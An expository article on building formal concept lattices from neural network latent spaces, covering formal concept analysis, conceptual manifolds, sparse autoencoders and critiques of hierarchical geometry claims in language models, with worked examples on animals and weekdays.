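# Building concept lattices from the latent spaces of neural networks

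## What latent spaces, conceptual manifolds and concept lattices are

A deep neural network turns each image, word or sentence it receives into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Related inputs tend to end up near one another. Building a concept lattice from such a space means using the positions of the points to work out which concepts fall under which others, as people do when they class every eagle as a bird and every bird as an animal.

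Formal concept analysis (FCA), a branch of lattice theory that Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, takes a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes and derives a set of concepts and their order. A neural network represents inputs as points in a latent space, so building a lattice from it requires either making a table out of those points or finding a method that doesn't need one. The practical motive is to inspect what a network has learned. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods that link human concepts to the internal representations of image-recognition networks, Schwalbe (2022) has in mind safety assessors who want to know whether a network's internal representation is consistent with ordinary knowledge, for example that eyes usually belong to something that can move.

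### Activations as points

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for one input are its activations. If there are 768 of them, they are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. Schwalbe calls the vector space of a layer's outputs the latent space of that layer, so a network with twenty layers has twenty latent spaces, and the same photograph is a different point in each. Spaces of this size are common in the field. For example, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents photographs as points with 768 coordinates and sentences from reviews as points with 1,536.

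Training determines where the points lie. The philosopher Jun Otsuka illustrates this with word2vec, an early network for representing words, in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (2024). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word enters as a list of 10,000 numbers, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so all words start equally far apart. The network maps these lists to vectors with a few hundred dimensions, and words with similar meanings come to point in similar directions. Some arithmetic on the vectors also reflects meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "male" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "female" gives a vector close to "queen". The individual coordinates, though, usually have no particular meaning, and no single coordinate represents royalty.

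The regions that concepts occupy may also have simple shapes. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, reported evidence from Tetkova and colleagues that pretraining makes these regions more convex, meaning the straight line between two members of a concept tends to stay inside the concept's region.

### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data occupy only thin, low-dimensional parts of a space that may have several hundred dimensions, because most combinations of features never occur. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, even if it bends over longer distances. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional plane, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards.

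Otsuka gives the example of a chart that plots people by height and weight. If a fixed rule determined weight from height, everyone would lie on one curve, and a single dimension would be enough to describe them. Where the curve bends, straight-line distance can be misleading, because two people could be close together on the chart but far apart along the curve, and nobody could fall in the gap between them.

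If the hypothesis holds, different concepts should appear as different manifolds in the latent space. A conceptual manifold is one that holds the instances of a single concept. Otsuka's example is the human face, as represented by a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network with one part that encodes an image as a point and another that decodes points back into images. During training, the VAE adds a little random noise to each encoded point, so neighbouring points have to decode into similar pictures. If one moves in small steps from the point for a face with glasses to the point for a face without, decoding at each step, the first face changes smoothly into the second, as shown in images that Otsuka adapts from Higgins and colleagues (2016). Otsuka concludes that the VAE represents faces as a manifold whose points are joined by smooth curves, and that small displacements on it match changes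 that could happen to a real face.

The noise used in training a VAE puts direct pressure on its latent space to be smooth. A network trained only to classify pictures has no such direct pressure, so whether it has a face manifold must be measured. Even a perfect face manifold only places similar faces near each other, without showing which concepts fall under more general ones. FCA derives that hierarchy from a table of objects and their attributes.

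### Formal contexts and formal concepts

The field's textbook is Ganter and Wille's *Formal Concept Analysis* (2024), now in its second edition, and Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, restates the basic definitions for newcomers. A formal context has three parts: a set G of objects, a set M of attributes, and a relation I that pairs an object with an attribute whenever the object has it. On paper it is a table with crosses. Here is a small one, made up for illustration:

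| | flies | feathered | swims | mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | × | | |
| penguin | | × | × | |
| bat | × | | | × |
| dolphin | | | × | × |

Two derivation operators map between sets of objects and sets of attributes. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of all attributes that every object in A has. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of all objects that have every attribute in B. For example, {eagle, penguin}′ = {feathered}, and {flies, feathered}′ = {eagle}. Adding objects to A can remove attributes from A′ but never add any. If A is empty, A′ is the full set of attributes, because A contains no object that lacks one.

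A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set A is its extent and the set B its intent, and each determines the other. The pair ({eagle, penguin}, {feathered}) is a formal concept. The pair ({eagle}, {flies}) fails both conditions, because the eagle also has feathers and the bat also flies. In their lecture notes *Formal Concept Analysis*, Ganter and Stumme (2003) describe a formal concept visually as a rectangle full of crosses that cannot be extended in either direction, after the rows and columns are reordered as needed. The idea of a concept as a pair of extent and intent is much older than the mathematics, and Ignatov traces it to the Port-Royal Logic of 1662.

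Applying both operators in turn to a set A of objects gives its closure, A″, which is the set of all objects that have every attribute the members of A share. Closure never removes an object from the set, adding objects to the set never shrinks its closure, and closing a set a second time changes nothing. *Formal Concept Analysis* (2025), a paper on analysing variability that shares the textbook's title, gives an example using a table of modelling tools. Two of the tools, Erwin-DM and ER-Studio, share four attributes. A third, Magic-Draw, also has all four, so the closure of the pair contains all three tools.

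Sets of attributes can also be closed, and doing so reveals rules. Ganter and Stumme tabulate the airlines of the Star Alliance against the regions they served. Every airline in the table that flew to both Europe and the United States also flew to Asia Pacific, so closing the set {Europe, United States} adds Asia Pacific to it. In FCA, such a rule is called an implication. This one holds for the airlines in the table, but adding another airline could make it false.

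The extents of a table are exactly its closed sets of objects, which gives a slow but simple recipe for finding all formal concepts: go through every set X of objects and write down the pair (X″, X′). Four animals make sixteen sets. Six of them (the four sets of three animals, the pair of eagle and dolphin, and the pair of penguin and bat) have no attribute in common and therefore close up to the whole set. What remains is ten formal concepts:

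| | Extent | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | eagle, penguin, bat, dolphin | none |
| 2 | eagle, bat | flies |
| 3 | eagle, penguin | feathered |
| 4 | penguin, dolphin | swims |
| 5 | bat, dolphin | mammal |
| 6 | eagle | flies, feathered |
| 7 | penguin | feathered, swims |
| 8 | bat | flies, mammal |
| 9 | dolphin | swims, mammal |
| 10 | none | flies, feathered, swims, mammal |

### Order, meet and join

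One formal concept lies below another, written (A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂), when A₁ is contained in A₂. Equivalently, B₂ is contained in B₁, since the narrower concept has more attributes. The set of all formal concepts, ordered this way, is the concept lattice of the table.

The eagle's concept lies below both "flies" and "feathered". Neither of these lies below the other, because the bat flies but has no feathers, and the penguin has feathers but doesn't fly. A node in a tree has at most one parent, so this lattice is not a tree. Ganter and Stumme call the pattern multiple inheritance. Putting the four animals into a tree would require choosing which attribute to split on first. If the first split is "feathered" against "mammal", as a zoologist would choose, "flies" appears on two separate branches, and nothing in the tree shows that it is the same property.

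Any two formal concepts have a meet, the most general concept below both, and a join, the most specific concept above both:

(A₁, B₁) ∧ (A₂, B₂) = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (B₁ ∪ B₂)″)

(A₁, B₁) ∨ (A₂, B₂) = ((A₁ ∪ A₂)″, B₁ ∩ B₂)

The meet of "flies" and "feathered" is the eagle's concept. The join of the eagle's concept and the penguin's is "feathered". A join can contain more objects than the union of the concepts it combines. For example, the union of the animals that fly and the mammals is eagle, bat and dolphin. These three share no attribute, so closure adds the penguin, and the join is the top concept. FCA has no concept of "things that fly or are mammals" unless somebody adds a column for it.

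Any collection of formal concepts, not just a pair, has a meet and a join, so the concepts form a complete lattice. The basic theorem of FCA, which Ignatov sets out, guarantees this for every formal context, even a table filled in at random. Obtaining a lattice from a network's activations is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network organises anything as a lattice.

The concepts in the lattice depend on the table. Adding a duck that flies, swims and has feathers raises the number of formal concepts from ten to eleven. The eagle now shares its old concept with the duck, and the combination of flying and swimming, which had no instance before, now has one. Ganter and Stumme write that a lattice diagram can be only as correct and complete as its formal context, and that a formal concept is much narrower than what people ordinarily mean by a concept. There is no set of all chairs,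 for instance, because whether something counts as a chair is partly a matter of interpretation.

A concept lattice can have as many as 2^n formal concepts, where n is the number of objects or the number of attributes, whichever is smaller. Lattices built from real tables usually have far fewer, but they are still hard to take in. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) reports 64,315 concepts for AwA2, a table of 50 animal classes and 85 attributes.

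### Otsuka's four accounts of concepts

The face manifold and the animal table come from different accounts of what a concept is. Otsuka distinguishes four such accounts and pairs each with a branch of mathematics.

Abstraction is the oldest account of concepts, going back to Aristotle. On this account, people arrive at the concept of a mammal by leaving out whatever distinguishes humans, tigers and dogs. In the mathematics of lattices, leaving out differences is a join and combining requirements is a meet, as when someone combines human and horse to get a centaur. Formal concept analysis (FCA) is the modern form of this approach. The usual objection is that few everyday concepts have a clean set of defining attributes.

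That objection leads to the similarity account, whose philosophical source is Wittgenstein's remark that games share no common property and are linked by family resemblance. Here a concept is a cluster in a metric space, meaning a space with a distance between any two points. One distance that Otsuka gives is the weighted sum

d(a, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

where xᵢ(a) is the value of object a on dimension i and wᵢ is the weight of that dimension. Clusters explain something that lattices cannot. People are slower and less reliable at classifying an eel as a fish than a trout, and on the similarity account this is because the eel lies further from the centre of the cluster. In a table of defining attributes, eel and trout are equally fish. Word embeddings such as word2vec belong to this account.

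The functional account, which Otsuka takes from the philosophers Hermann Lotze and Ernst Cassirer, holds that a concept is a rule relating features to one another. Lotze wrote this as S = F(a, b, c, …), rather than as the sum S = a + b + c. For example, how an animal breathes has to suit how it moves, so part of having the concept "animal" is knowing which combinations of features can occur. Geometrically, a constraint of the form f(x) = r defines a surface in the space of all combinations, and if f is smooth and well-behaved, that surface is a manifold. Conceptual manifolds fit this account, though Otsuka notes in a footnote that the manifold hypothesis does not require every manifold in the data to come from such an equation.

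On the invariance account, grasping something as a face means knowing how its appearance would change, and what would stay the same, if the head turned or the light shifted. Such transformations form a group, which means that doing nothing is one of them, each has another that undoes it, and the way successive transformations are bracketed makes no difference. Higgins and colleagues (2018) used groups to define disentangled representations. Suppose the group splits into independent kinds of change, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. The latent space Z is disentangled if it splits into corresponding parts, Z = Z₁ × … × Zₙ, so that changes of kind Gᵢ affect only Zᵢ. If making the hair longer also changes its colour, the representation is entangled. Of the three geometric or group-theoretic accounts, this one comes closest to supplying attributes, because each Zᵢ can serve as an independent feature.

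In May 2026 Otsuka (2026) deposited a new version of the paper under the same title, and its abstract keeps the same four accounts.

Otsuka makes no claim about which of them describes human thinking and is interested instead in how the mathematics connects. Lattices and groups are algebraic structures, while metric spaces and manifolds are geometric. The abstract of a talk, *Algebraic and Geometrical Structures of Concepts*, suggests that the two kinds might be joined by the neo-Kantian view that a concept is a constraint on what is possible, since such a constraint can take the form of a lattice or a manifold. This view gives a reason to look for a mathematical connection but does not supply one.

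### Digging from both ends

Otsuka also contrasts two approaches. A feature-first approach starts with explicit features, such as colour, size or having feathers, and combines them into concepts. FCA works this way, and its weak point is that somebody has to decide which attributes matter and which objects have them. The builders of early expert systems struggled to extract this knowledge from human experts, a difficulty known as Feigenbaum's bottleneck. In a representation-first approach, researchers start with a trained network and then look for features as directions or dimensions of its latent space. Nobody has to list the attributes in advance, but the resulting features are generally hard to interpret.

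Otsuka compares the two approaches to digging a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain, and says the challenge for current research on concepts is to make them meet. The comparison is good but slightly too hopeful, because engineers survey the mountain first and know that the two shafts will join. There is no such assurance with networks, since the features a network uses may not match any attribute that a person would think to write down.

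Much of the work that starts from the network relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that attributes correspond to directions in latent space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives a precise version for yes-or-no attributes. A vector d represents attribute m if adding any positive multiple of d to a point makes m more probable and leaves unchanged the probability of every attribute that can vary independently of m. Such a direction shows only how to make m more or less probable, but each entry in a table must record whether an object has the attribute. Xiong therefore adds a threshold τ for each attribute and counts an object at point v as having m when v · d ≥ τ. The objects with m are then those on one side of a flat boundary. A direction and a threshold for every attribute give a complete table, from which a concept lattice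 can be derived.

Xiong's construction still requires the attributes to be specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce candidates without this. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Zhang and colleagues describe an encoder that turns a point x of n coordinates into a list a of d feature activations, where d is usually larger than n, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training makes the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping most entries of a at zero. For sparsity, one common design adds a penalty λ‖a‖₁ on the total activation, and another, called Top-K, lets at most k entries be positive for any input. Researchers use SAEs because a single neuron of the original network often responds to several unrelated things, and they hope that sparse features will be easier to interpret one at a time.

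Zhang and colleagues then treat the SAE as a formal context. The data points are the objects, the SAE's neurons are the attributes, and a data point has an attribute when the corresponding neuron is active on it. The neurons have no labels, so people usually label them by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. The two derivation operators show how this can go wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' example, three neurons are active on every picture of a tiger, so all three are among the tigers' shared attributes. One of them is also active on every car. Someone who looked only at tigers might label that neuron "tiger", but its extent consists of both tigers and cars.

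## Why a manifold does not determine a lattice

Attribute directions with thresholds and SAE neurons are two ways to turn points into a table, but the points do not determine which attributes to use. Two researchers could agree on the position of every point in a latent space and the shape of every conceptual manifold in it, yet choose different attributes and get different lattices. Philosophers raised some of these difficulties before neural networks existed, as objections to the view that a concept is a list of shared attributes.

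### A law and a list

Lotze objected that lists treat all of a concept's features alike, whereas in S = F(a, b, c, …) the features "mutually determine each other", in the words Otsuka quotes. The concept "healthy food" covers kale, whole grains and lentils, but someone who had memorised only those three could not tell whether it also covers chickpeas. Otsuka suggests a function that maps each food to its calories, fibre, protein and so on, and counts the food as healthy if the result falls in a certain region. The function also covers foods that nobody has listed.

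According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lotze held that forming concepts belongs to thought proper and not to psychological abstraction, and that thought adds to the mere flow of ideas a reason for connecting them. Even a manifold doesn't meet that standard, because it shows that features vary together but not why they should.

The intent of a formal concept is a list of attributes, so building a lattice from a manifold should lose some information. Researchers have found calendar terms on rough circles inside language models. To illustrate the loss, suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around an idealized circle of radius 1. Their coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, and rotating by 51.4 degrees moves each day to the next.

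Xiong's recipe turns this circle into a table. Take seven attribute directions, one pointing at each day, and give them all the same threshold τ. A day's score on a direction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the day itself, 0.62 for the days next to it, −0.22 for days two steps away and −0.90 for days three steps away. The choice of τ then settles how many days have each attribute:

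| Threshold τ | Days with each attribute | Formal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3 in a row | 23 |
| −0.5 | 5 in a row | 51 |

Every row uses the same circle, but the number of concepts varies. At 0.8 there is one attribute per day, and the nine concepts are the seven single days plus the top and bottom. At 0.2 there is one attribute per run of three consecutive days. The overlaps between these runs give shorter runs (Monday–Wednesday and Tuesday–Thursday share Tuesday and Wednesday), so there are seven runs each of three, two and one days, which with the top and bottom make 23 concepts.

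The one-day lattice does not preserve the order of the week. All 5,040 orderings of the days give the same diagram, and the join of Monday and Tuesday is the whole week, as is the join of Monday and Thursday. The three-day lattice keeps some of the order, since the join of Monday and Tuesday is just those two days and the join of Monday and Wednesday is the run of three. But it contains no rotation, and reversing the week leaves it unchanged, so the lattice alone cannot show whether Saturday comes before or after Friday.

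The weekend has no special place in either lattice. In the one-day lattice, the closure of Saturday and Sunday is the whole week, so the weekend isn't a concept. In the three-day lattice the pair is a concept, but so is every other pair of neighbouring days, and all seven have the same position. This has to happen, because shifting every day forward by one maps the set of attributes onto itself and carries Saturday–Sunday to Sunday–Monday. Adding a "weekend" column to the three-day table only gives the existing pair a label, and the number of concepts stays at 23. The geometry of a perfect circle can't favour the weekend, but a real network might place Saturday and Sunday closer together than other neighbours, and its geometry could then do so.

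A well-chosen table can keep more of the manifold than this suggests. *Topology of nerves and formal concepts* (Ayzenberg, 2019) collects the relevant results from topology. If no row or column of the table is completely full or completely empty, then the lattice without its top and bottom concepts has the same shape as the pattern of overlaps between the attributes, up to homotopy (continuous stretching and shrinking). If the attributes are regions that cover a space, and every overlap between them can shrink to a single point, then under mild technical conditions that pattern has the same shape as the space. In the three-day table, the 21 concepts between top and bottom therefore have the shape of a loop. Ayzenberg also covers the surface of a ring doughnut with nine discs, and 36 concepts are enough to recover its shape.

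The lattice also contains implications, which the pattern of overlaps alone does not. For example, any day in both Monday–Wednesday and Wednesday–Friday is also in Tuesday–Thursday. This implication is a kind of law, and Otsuka sees no contradiction in reading a lattice as a record of the constraints within a concept.

This is a good answer, but a loop is very coarse information, since the months would give the same one. Recovering the loop also depends on the size of the regions. The one-day table gives seven separate points and no loop. In the five-day table, Monday–Friday and Friday–Tuesday overlap in two separate pieces, so the condition on overlaps fails and the loop disappears. Choosing regions of the right size requires knowing something about the manifold beforehand.

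The implications also depend on which objects were sampled. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, Xiong's construction is particularly simple and the space contains points with every possible combination of attributes. Three such attributes, for example, divide the space into eight nonempty parts. The directions therefore rule nothing out, and any implication in the table must come from which parts the objects occupy. Lotze's law appears in the table only as missing combinations, and a combination can be missing because it is impossible or because nobody sampled it.

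### Cherries, raw meat and grue

If leaving out differences is enough to form a concept, any two concepts have a more general one above them. Lotze's counterexample was cherries and raw meat, which would give something like "red juicy food", a concept that seems useless. A similar problem arises for regions in a latent space. Merging the regions for humans, dogs and whales might give "mammal", but one can merge any other regions just as easily. Philosophers' stock example of such an arbitrary grouping is "grue", which covers green things observed before a certain time and blue things observed after it.

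In a footnote, Otsuka replies that Lotze's objection assumes a Boolean lattice, in which, roughly speaking, any union of concepts is a concept too. FCA doesn't assume this, because its join takes the closure of the union. A made-up table of foods shows how much protection that gives:

| | fruit | from an animal | red | juicy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | × | | × | × |
| banana | × | | | |
| raw meat | | × | × | × |
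| cheese | | × | | |

With only the columns "fruit" and "from an animal", cherry and raw meat share no attributes, so closure adds the banana and the cheese, and the join is the harmless top concept, "food". With all four columns, cherry and raw meat share "red" and "juicy", and no other food in the table has both, so Lotze's junk concept is a formal concept. Closure blocks an arbitrary join only when nobody has listed the attributes that would justify it. Likewise, if somebody adds a column for grue, the derivation operators work on it exactly as they would on a column for green.

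The same is true when we use a network's own features. Zhang and colleagues start from a human concept, find the SAE neurons that cover all of it, and then find everything that those neurons jointly cover. If the result is the original concept, they call it a fixed point. In the weekday example, the weekend is a fixed point of the three-day table but not of the one-day table. Whether a human concept is a fixed point in a real network likewise depends on which neurons the SAE has.

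One could instead restrict the shape of the regions, for example by requiring them to be convex. Xiong's construction does this automatically, since each attribute is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) and any overlap of half-spaces is convex. Convexity rules out a region in two separate pieces but still allows "red juicy food", which is the overlap of two half-spaces. Xiong also writes the geometric join of two concepts as the union of their regions without closure, which is the operation Lotze objected to. This union need not be convex, and Xiong then approximates it with a cone.

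### Typical and borderline cases

With yes-or-no entries, an eel counts as a fish just as much as a trout does, and vague concepts get sharp borders. Otsuka notes that sharp definitions are particularly awkward for biological species, where variation is normal.

The natural remedy is fuzzy membership, and Xiong provides it. An object at point v has the attribute with direction d and threshold τ to the degree

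P = σ(α(v · d − τ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the positive number α controls how steeply. As an invented example, let τ = 0 and α = 2 for the attribute "fish", and let the trout, the salmon and the eel have values of v · d equal to 2, 1 and 0.3. Their degrees of membership are then 0.98, 0.88 and 0.65, which is roughly what one would want.

To get a lattice, however, Xiong picks a confidence level δ and puts a cross wherever P ≥ δ. A little algebra shows that this is the same as requiring

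v · d ≥ τ + (1/α) ln(δ/(1 − δ))

so the confidence level only moves the threshold, and at δ = 0.5 it doesn't even do that. In the example, all three are fish at 0.5, the eel drops out at 0.7 and the salmon at 0.9. Whichever level one picks, the remaining members are all equal again. One could keep the whole family of lattices, one for each δ, and treat the objects that survive the longest as the most typical. That seems sensible to me­thodical readers of a single attribute, but with many attributes a small change in δ can reorganise everything, as the jump from 9 to 23 concepts on the weekday circle shows.

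Xiong also defines a graded score for how far one concept falls under another. This score isn't the kind of order a lattice needs, because it is a weighted average of values of σ, which never reaches 1, so a concept doesn't fall fully under itself. Fuzzy versions of FCA keep the degrees throughout and still produce a complete lattice, but someone has to choose a rule for combining the degrees, and different rules can give different lattices.

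### Who supplies the attributes

Every reply so far depends on a good list of attributes, so Feigenbaum's bottleneck returns: such lists are hard to get from human experts. One modern answer is to ask a language model. Xiong took terms for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose some for each domain, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", and then fill in every cell of the table.

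This removes most of the labour, but the attributes still have to be chosen. The prompt specified salient attributes that help with classification, so the list will tend to contain properties that people already write about. It is unlikely to include a feature that the network relies on but nobody has named. Xiong also treats the finished table as the ground truth, so any mistakes by GPT-4o become part of the standard.

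The alternative is to look for attributes inside the network, usually with the help of examples. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples don't determine which concept one has found. Network dissection, one of the methods Räz reviews, compares the image regions that most activate a neuron with regions that a separate program has labelled. Bau and colleagues used it on a network trained to recognise scenes, and reported that the network had learned "airplane" as a step towards recognising airfields and hangars. Räz has two objections. First, the labelling program has a fixed vocabulary, so even the best match may be wrong. Philosophers of science call this the argument from a bad lot. Second, a person who looks at the regions directly can also misread them, because the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal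 bars where the person sees a plane. Quine called the general problem the indeterminacy of reference.

Another method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets users supply examples of a concept along with random counterexamples. It finds the flat boundary that best separates their activations, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. More examples help, but users can never supply all of them. If only 20 pictures were possible and the examples and counterexamples settled 12 of them, the other 8 could each go either way, so 2⁸ = 256 different attributes would still fit.

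Two attributes with the same column in the data table sit at the same node of the lattice. If every plane in the data is a shiny tube with bars, and every shiny tube with bars is a plane, no calculation on the table can separate the two. The data would have to include a counterexample, such as a picture of a barred metal pipe.

Räz still takes these methods as evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts, and proposes combining methods that fail in different ways. For example, feature visualisation uses optimisation to build an artificial image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. TCAV does not rely on optimisation in this way, so agreement between the two should be some evidence for a result. Räz also suggests synthetic datasets that label intermediate concepts too, such as body parts and textures. The main difficulty, as Räz acknowledges, is again the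 bottleneck of finding a principled system of labels.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, had nine methods sort everyday items into categories and compared the results with human judgments. People class a crowbar as a carpenter's tool, but all four methods that used word embeddings grouped it with birds. The embedding of "crowbar" had a cosine similarity of 0.735 with "crow" and at most 0.32 with any other tool, apparently because the first part of the word dominated the embedding. Shani points out that the four methods used the same vectors, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

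### Every table has a lattice

The basic theorem of FCA guarantees a lattice for every table, so finding one would not be a discovery even with a perfect list of attributes. To see why the theorem holds, consider the intersection of any collection of extents. It contains exactly the objects that have every attribute in all the corresponding intents, so it is also an extent and serves as the meet. The join is the intersection of all extents that contain every extent in the collection, and at least one such extent exists because the set of all objects is an extent. This proof works regardless of which cells of the table have crosses.

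Xiong's first theorem, "Existence of Lattice Geometry", states that attribute directions with thresholds yield a complete lattice at any confidence level. The same is true of directions picked at random, or of an untrained network. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that their lattice of concepts and neurons is complete, which would be true whatever the neurons responded to. The theorem therefore doesn't support Xiong's claim that language models encode concept lattices, which has to rest on the experiments.

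A large lattice isn't a discovery either. Sakurai (2021), in *On formal concepts of random formal contexts*, worked out how many formal concepts a random table has on average. Let each cell have a cross with probability q, independently of the others. A given set of a objects and b attributes is a formal concept if three things hold. All the cells where they meet have crosses, each of the d remaining attributes is missing from at least one of the a objects, and each of the c remaining objects lacks at least one of the b attributes. The probability of this is

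q^(ab) · (1 − q^a)^d · (1 − q^b)^c

and adding it up over all choices of objects and attributes gives the average. For tables of four objects and four attributes with q = ½, the sum comes to about 5.9. The table of eagle, penguin, bat and dolphin, which has crosses in exactly half its cells, has ten. Sakurai also randomises which of n items are objects and which are attributes, and proves that with even odds throughout, the average eventually exceeds n^(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. The estimates in the proof only guarantee this for n above about ten billion, so it is a statement about the trend and not a forecast for tables of ordinary size.

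One could reply that the interesting question is which lattice results, for instance whether "eagle" comes out below "bird", rather than whether there is one. A claim about which lattice results is worth testing, but it needs a comparison with chance, using shuffled tables or untrained networks. Random tables also have to be chosen with some care. *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions (2018)* describes tossing a coin for each cell as the usual method, and proposes a different random model that could serve as a baseline. Listing all the tables instead is infeasible, since six attributes already allow 2⁶⁴ tables with no two objects alike.

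### What geometry and algebra each support

Shani's experiment with the crowbar was part of a wider comparison of ten mathematical frameworks, from geometry and probability to game theory. Shani lists thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts, and rates how directly each framework supports each of them. A framework supports an operation "naturally" if one of its standard constructions already does the job with few extra assumptions. These are the ratings for geometry, which includes vector spaces and embeddings, and for algebra, which includes lattices and groups:

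| | Geometry | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | analogy, categorisation, discrimination, learning, similarity | abstraction, composition |
| Possible, but not primary | abstraction, composition, contextualisation, generalisation, revision | analogy, categorisation, discrimination, generalisation, inference, revision, similarity |
| Needs outside machinery | communication, grounding, inference | communication, contextualisation, grounding, learning |

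The two lists in the top row don't overlap. Distances directly give similarity, and a network can learn a geometry from data, but distances don't specify how to build a complex concept out of simple ones. Meets and joins specify how to combine concepts but provide no way to acquire them. This is a fair summary of why someone would want to get from a manifold to a lattice, and why that step needs something the manifold doesn't supply. The ratings are Shani's judgments, not measurements. For example, the abstract credits vector-based models with generalisation, which the table rates as possible but not primary for geometry.

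The categorisation experiment gives the ratings some support. Grouping embeddings by distance, with as many groups as there were human categories, matched the human category for 60.7% of items, compared with 39.4% for a method based on a concept lattice. Shani warns against reading this as a ranking, with good reason. The lattice method used lists of properties rather than embeddings, and it covered 569 items rather than 952. It also had to put each item in exactly one group, which discards the overlapping concepts that distinguish a lattice from a sorting into separate groups.

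## Finding the geometry of a concept in a network

Before choosing attributes for a particular network, a researcher has to find the concept's geometry in that network. This requires selecting a layer, a set of objects to represent in it, and a way to measure the shape they form.

A concept's geometry can be studied in three parts of a language model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an input table gives each token one vector, its embedding. For each occurrence of a token, the hidden layers then compute new vectors that depend on the preceding words. A second table gives each token another vector, its unembedding, and the model scores each candidate for the next token by the dot product of its unembedding with the final hidden vector. Each table has one vector for "Georgia", whether the text is about the country or the American state, while the hidden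 layers compute a different one in each context.

Some shapes appear only in certain layers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the days of the week are arranged in a circle in many, but not all, layers of two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The choice of objects matters too, because each object becomes a row of the formal context. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, point out that methods based on single tokens cannot test whether "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player", since neither is a single token. They instead use hidden-layer vectors, with a linear map from the narrower concept's vector at an early layer to the broader concept's vector at a later one.

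### Directions and right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give the best-known geometric account of hierarchy in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the unembeddings of Google's small open model Gemma-2B and repeated the work on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They looked for a vector for each attribute. The vector for "animal", for example, should raise the odds of animal words against other words without changing the odds among animal words.

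Adding a vector ℓ to the final hidden vector changes the log-odds between two tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), where g(y) is a rescaled version of y's unembedding. A perfect animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word. With a suitable origin,

ℓ_animal · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

where b is a positive constant. This would be an ideal column for a formal context, because every threshold between 0 and b gives the same crosses. It also leaves no room for typicality, though Park and colleagues expect real words to scatter around the two values.

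The hierarchy comes from a second requirement, that adding the animal vector should not change the odds of mammals against other animals. The direction that does change those odds is the step from "animal" to "mammal", ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, and Park and colleagues prove that this step is perpendicular to the parent's vector, ℓ_animal. With invented numbers, if "animal" is (3, 0) and "mammal" is (3, 4), the step is (0, 4), which is perpendicular to (3, 0). The mammal vector itself is not perpendicular to the animal vector (their cosine is 0.6), because a mammal has everything that makes something an animal.

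The right angles depend on a rescaling called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the original unembedding, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. Whitening gives the token vectors the same spread in every direction. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the average, the right angles disappeared.

The experiments used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Each concept's vector was estimated from 70% of its words, using a method that looks for a direction along which those words are close to one another and far from other words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. Shuffling the unembeddings among the words brought the held-out members' scores close to 0. Across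 the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the vector from the parent to its child was also close to 0.

Park and colleagues also report an intervention that adds the vector from "plant" to "animal". It raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. But these numbers follow from the dot-product formula whatever text the model is reading, so they don't test the geometry independently. The change also varied across pairs of mammals and reptiles, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

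### The same right angles in random data

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on data that should not show a hierarchy. One dataset grouped emotion words, and another had five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated things each. Both produced similar right angles, and so did animal words with random, untrained unembeddings. In their abstract, they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

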